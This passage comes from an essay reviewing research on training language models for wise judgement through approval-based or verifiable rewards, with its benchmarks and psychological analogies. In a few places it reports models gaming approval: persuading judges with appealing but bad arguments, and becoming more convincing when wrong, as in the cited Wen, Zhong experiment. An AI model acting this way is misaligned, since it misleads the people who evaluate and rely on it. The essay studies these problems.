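| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The model trained for approval on chat prompts became almost as accurate at maths as the model trained with an automatic check, even though it never received a reference answer. Its reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning. Approval can therefore be a useful signal, at least when the people whose preferences shaped the reward model could often tell good work from bad.

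The chat scores are harder to interpret. A judge model preferred the trained model's responses, possibly because they were wiser, or only because they were more appealing. Chat training still had an advantage after a correction for length and formatting, but that correction does not account for bad arguments that persuade the judge.

Training on human preferences can encourage at least one part of intellectual humility, since it was one of the training stages that generally made Tulu 3 better at abstaining. But the parts of good judgement do not necessarily improve together. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on helpful responses degraded moral reasoning in English by 25.5 percentage points on its benchmark, while apparently teaching the model to acknowledge uncertainty. The model was trained to imitate those responses, so the result is not direct evidence about the effects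 of rewarding a model for approval.

### Scoring judgement without an answer key

Johnson and colleagues propose starting with tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning. A participant reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that seem impossible to compare, and reflects on what should happen next. Raters then score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance. For AI, the researchers want new and more detailed scenarios, so that a model cannot repeat published answers, and some dilemmas that an AI agent might itself face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could score the reflections if their ratings agree with human ratings. The researchers add that no benchmark can replace real-world experience, so developers should introduce such systems slowly.

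*MoReBench* (2025) comes close to this design. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas in which a model either advises a person or has to act on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them, such as identifying a particular person the decision affects. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to the response) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria a response meets.

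The criteria are meant to score the reasoning, whatever verdict it supports. As a test, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. Competent people can therefore agree to some extent on what good reasoning about a dilemma must consider, even when they disagree about what to do.

Fourteen models from 2025 met an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations against one another. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives lower averages.) In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked that students who relied on the tutor might think less independently and so play worse in tournaments.

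These scores depend on what a model writes down. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest, and the researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. For some commercial models, the benchmark could score only a summary of the chain of thought. A low score may therefore mean that a consideration played no part in the decision, or only that it did not appear in the text.

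A single response also cannot show whether a model would change its mind for good reasons. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes to test this by changing the situation in stages. Before the test, a panel of specialists, ethical reviewers and people with a stake in the decision agrees which responses are acceptable at each stage and which changes matter. Suppose that a model has rightly advised an organisation to publish some statistics without names:

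| What happens next | Model's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An audit finds that readers could identify people | Advises against publication | Adequate update |
| An audit finds that readers could identify people | Still advises publication | Failure to update |
| Someone insists on having the names as well | Still advises leaving them out | Stable judgement |
| Someone insists on having the names as well | Agrees to include them | Gives way to pressure |

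A model gets no credit for sticking to a decision that was wrong to begin with. If it should ask a question but gives firm advice instead, that stage counts as a failure, even if the advice happens to suit the facts. Later events also cannot turn a justified decision into a bad one. These rules would remove much of the luck that affects scores based on results.

Piran judges the action, the stated uncertainty and the stated reasons, not the process that produced them, so the test could establish that a model responds to the right changes, but not that it is wise in Johnson and colleagues' stricter sense. The test is also still a plan. Piran has run simulations to work out how large a trial would need to be, but has not shown that the scores predict good decisions.

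Any such test would need many different scenarios. *Wisdom reconsidered* reports a year-long study of 499 adults, who described how they had used intellectual humility, perspective taking and similar strategies in difficult experiences. The results supported the view that wise reasoning depends on context rather than being a single fixed trait. If models are similar, good judgement in medical dilemmas would be weak evidence of good judgement in business.

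### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

RLVR would matter more for such problems if the habits it strengthens, such as checking and changing course, also improved judgement. Yin and colleagues' results show some transfer. Training on maths with an automatic check raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 64.2%, although none of the training prompts were conversations. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 65.0%, so more training of that kind evidently did little to improve the conversational qualities the judge rewarded. Arena-Hard did not measure humility or the balancing of interests separately.

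*MoReBench* found no clear relationship between moral reasoning and ability in maths, code or general reasoning. Moral reasoning's correlations with these abilities, and with users' preferences in Chatbot Arena, lay between −0.245 and 0.216. This is limited evidence against transfer, because with 14 models a correlation has to reach about 0.53 before one can confidently distinguish it from zero. The models also differed in many ways besides their mathematical training. A better test would score the same model on moral dilemmas before and after RLVR.

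*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares versions of the same open models on risky choices. Training for mathematical reasoning consistently made choices more rational when the problem stated the odds. The effect was less consistent when the odds were implicit, which is closer to Ron's case. The researchers also tested models after each training stage and found no systematic effect from the stage with a verifiable reward. They suggest that the earlier stage, in which models imitate examples, may explain most of the difference.

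Skills can also transfer the other way, from social tasks to problems with checkable answers. *MARO* (2026) reports that training in simulated societies of several agents typically improved maths and instruction-following by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Some skills, such as planning within constraints, may therefore help with both kinds of problem. But metacognition does not always transfer, even between subjects with answer keys. For example, the models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their own accuracy on arithmetic did not keep that skill on medical questions.

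### The analogy with evolution

Johnson and colleagues base part of their doubt on how people acquired metacognition. They suspect that it is mainly a built-in evolutionary adaptation, because it is useful in every setting. People learn most object-level strategies from experience and from one another, because those strategies vary with the situation. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the role of culture in metacognition. If the same division holds for AI, experience alone is unlikely to give a model metacognition, partly because the loss is outcome-based.

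One can object that natural selection also works on outcomes. It never scored our ancestors' reasoning, only their survival and reproduction, and yet on this account it produced metacognition. The arithmetic even resembles GRPO's. If p is the share of a population with some trait, f the average number of offspring of those who have it, and F the average for the whole population, then:

share in the next generation = p × f ÷ F

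A trait spreads when its carriers do better than average, just as GRPO makes an answer more likely when it scores above its group's average. A careless animal that survives by luck passes on its traits just as surely as a careful one.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that evolution had advantages a training run lacks. It had enough time to build on tiny benefits. If carriers of a trait have only 1% more offspring than the rest, the trait takes about 440 generations to spread from 10% to 90% of the population, ignoring chance, and evolution had far longer than that. Evolution also took place in varied conditions. A shortcut that works against one predator or in one climate will often fail in the next, whereas a set of maths problems may never expose it. Finally, evolution shaped the brain's architecture, while training adjusts the parameters of a network whose layout the developers have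 already chosen.

Developers can reduce some of these differences. They can vary the training problems, and they also select on outcomes when they choose between architectures partly by results. Language models also start with pretraining on text by people who already had metacognition, and some base models check results and abandon failing approaches before any reinforcement learning. Outcome-based training might therefore only need to strengthen what the model has absorbed from people.

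The pressures on humans and models also differ. Johnson and colleagues note that human metacognition largely serves to save scarce mental resources. A reward for right answers that ignores length puts little pressure on a model to decide what is worth thinking about. A persuasive argument may also sway a judge who awards approval, but it cannot change a drought. The objection defeats any claim that selection on outcomes can never produce metacognition, but it gives little reason to expect a reward for approval to produce the perspectival kind.

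### What feedback teaches people

Psychologists have studied related questions by holding people accountable either for their results or for how they reached a judgement. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that accountability for procedure could improve the calibration of people's probability estimates, while accountability for outcomes tended to harm their judgement. Many researchers came to favour process accountability, although *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* points out that most real systems combine the two.

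Later experiments found limits to the benefit of process accountability. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. People held accountable for their process consistently did better than those held accountable for outcomes when each cue mattered separately, but not when the answer depended on how the cues combined. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports a negative result in its title.

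These findings transfer to models only loosely. Accountability affects people partly through their expectations. Someone who fears blame for a bad result may become anxious or cling to a failing plan, whereas a reward in GRPO changes the model's parameters after the attempt. The limit that de Langhe and colleagues found may be more relevant. Willa's problem resembles their harder tasks, because the same advice can suit one family and damage another depending on how the facts fit together. A reward for going through the right considerations one by one might not account for how they combine.

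The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments transfers better, because it concerns the information in the feedback rather than the learner's feelings. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment, and missing or biased in a wicked one. A meteorologist works in a kind environment, because they soon see whether each forecast was right. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) quotes a later version of the idea, in which an environment is wicked if the setting where someone learns does not match the setting where they apply what they have learned.

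Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. Many of the patients he picked out later developed the disease, which seemed to confirm his skill, but he was infecting them with his hands. A model trained for approval can be in a similar position because it influences the judgement that rewards it. The people in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers because training had made those answers more convincing. Maths with an automatic check is a much kinder learning environment, provided the problems a model later faces resemble those it trained on.

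Callaway and colleagues made the closest comparison with process-based training in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022). People planned routes through a network of locations and could pay to reveal what each location was worth before they moved. A computer had worked out the best planning strategy beforehand. People who received feedback on each choice of what to reveal learned to plan better than those who received feedback on their moves or none at all. The benefit lasted and carried over to a harder task.

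This supports Johnson and colleagues' proposal to reward the choice of strategy directly, and a developer could give a model the same kind of feedback on a similar task. But the tutor could score each planning step only because the task was simple enough for a computer to find the best strategy. Nobody can compute the best order for thinking through Willa's quarrel, so people would have to judge each step, and the reward would again depend on their approval.
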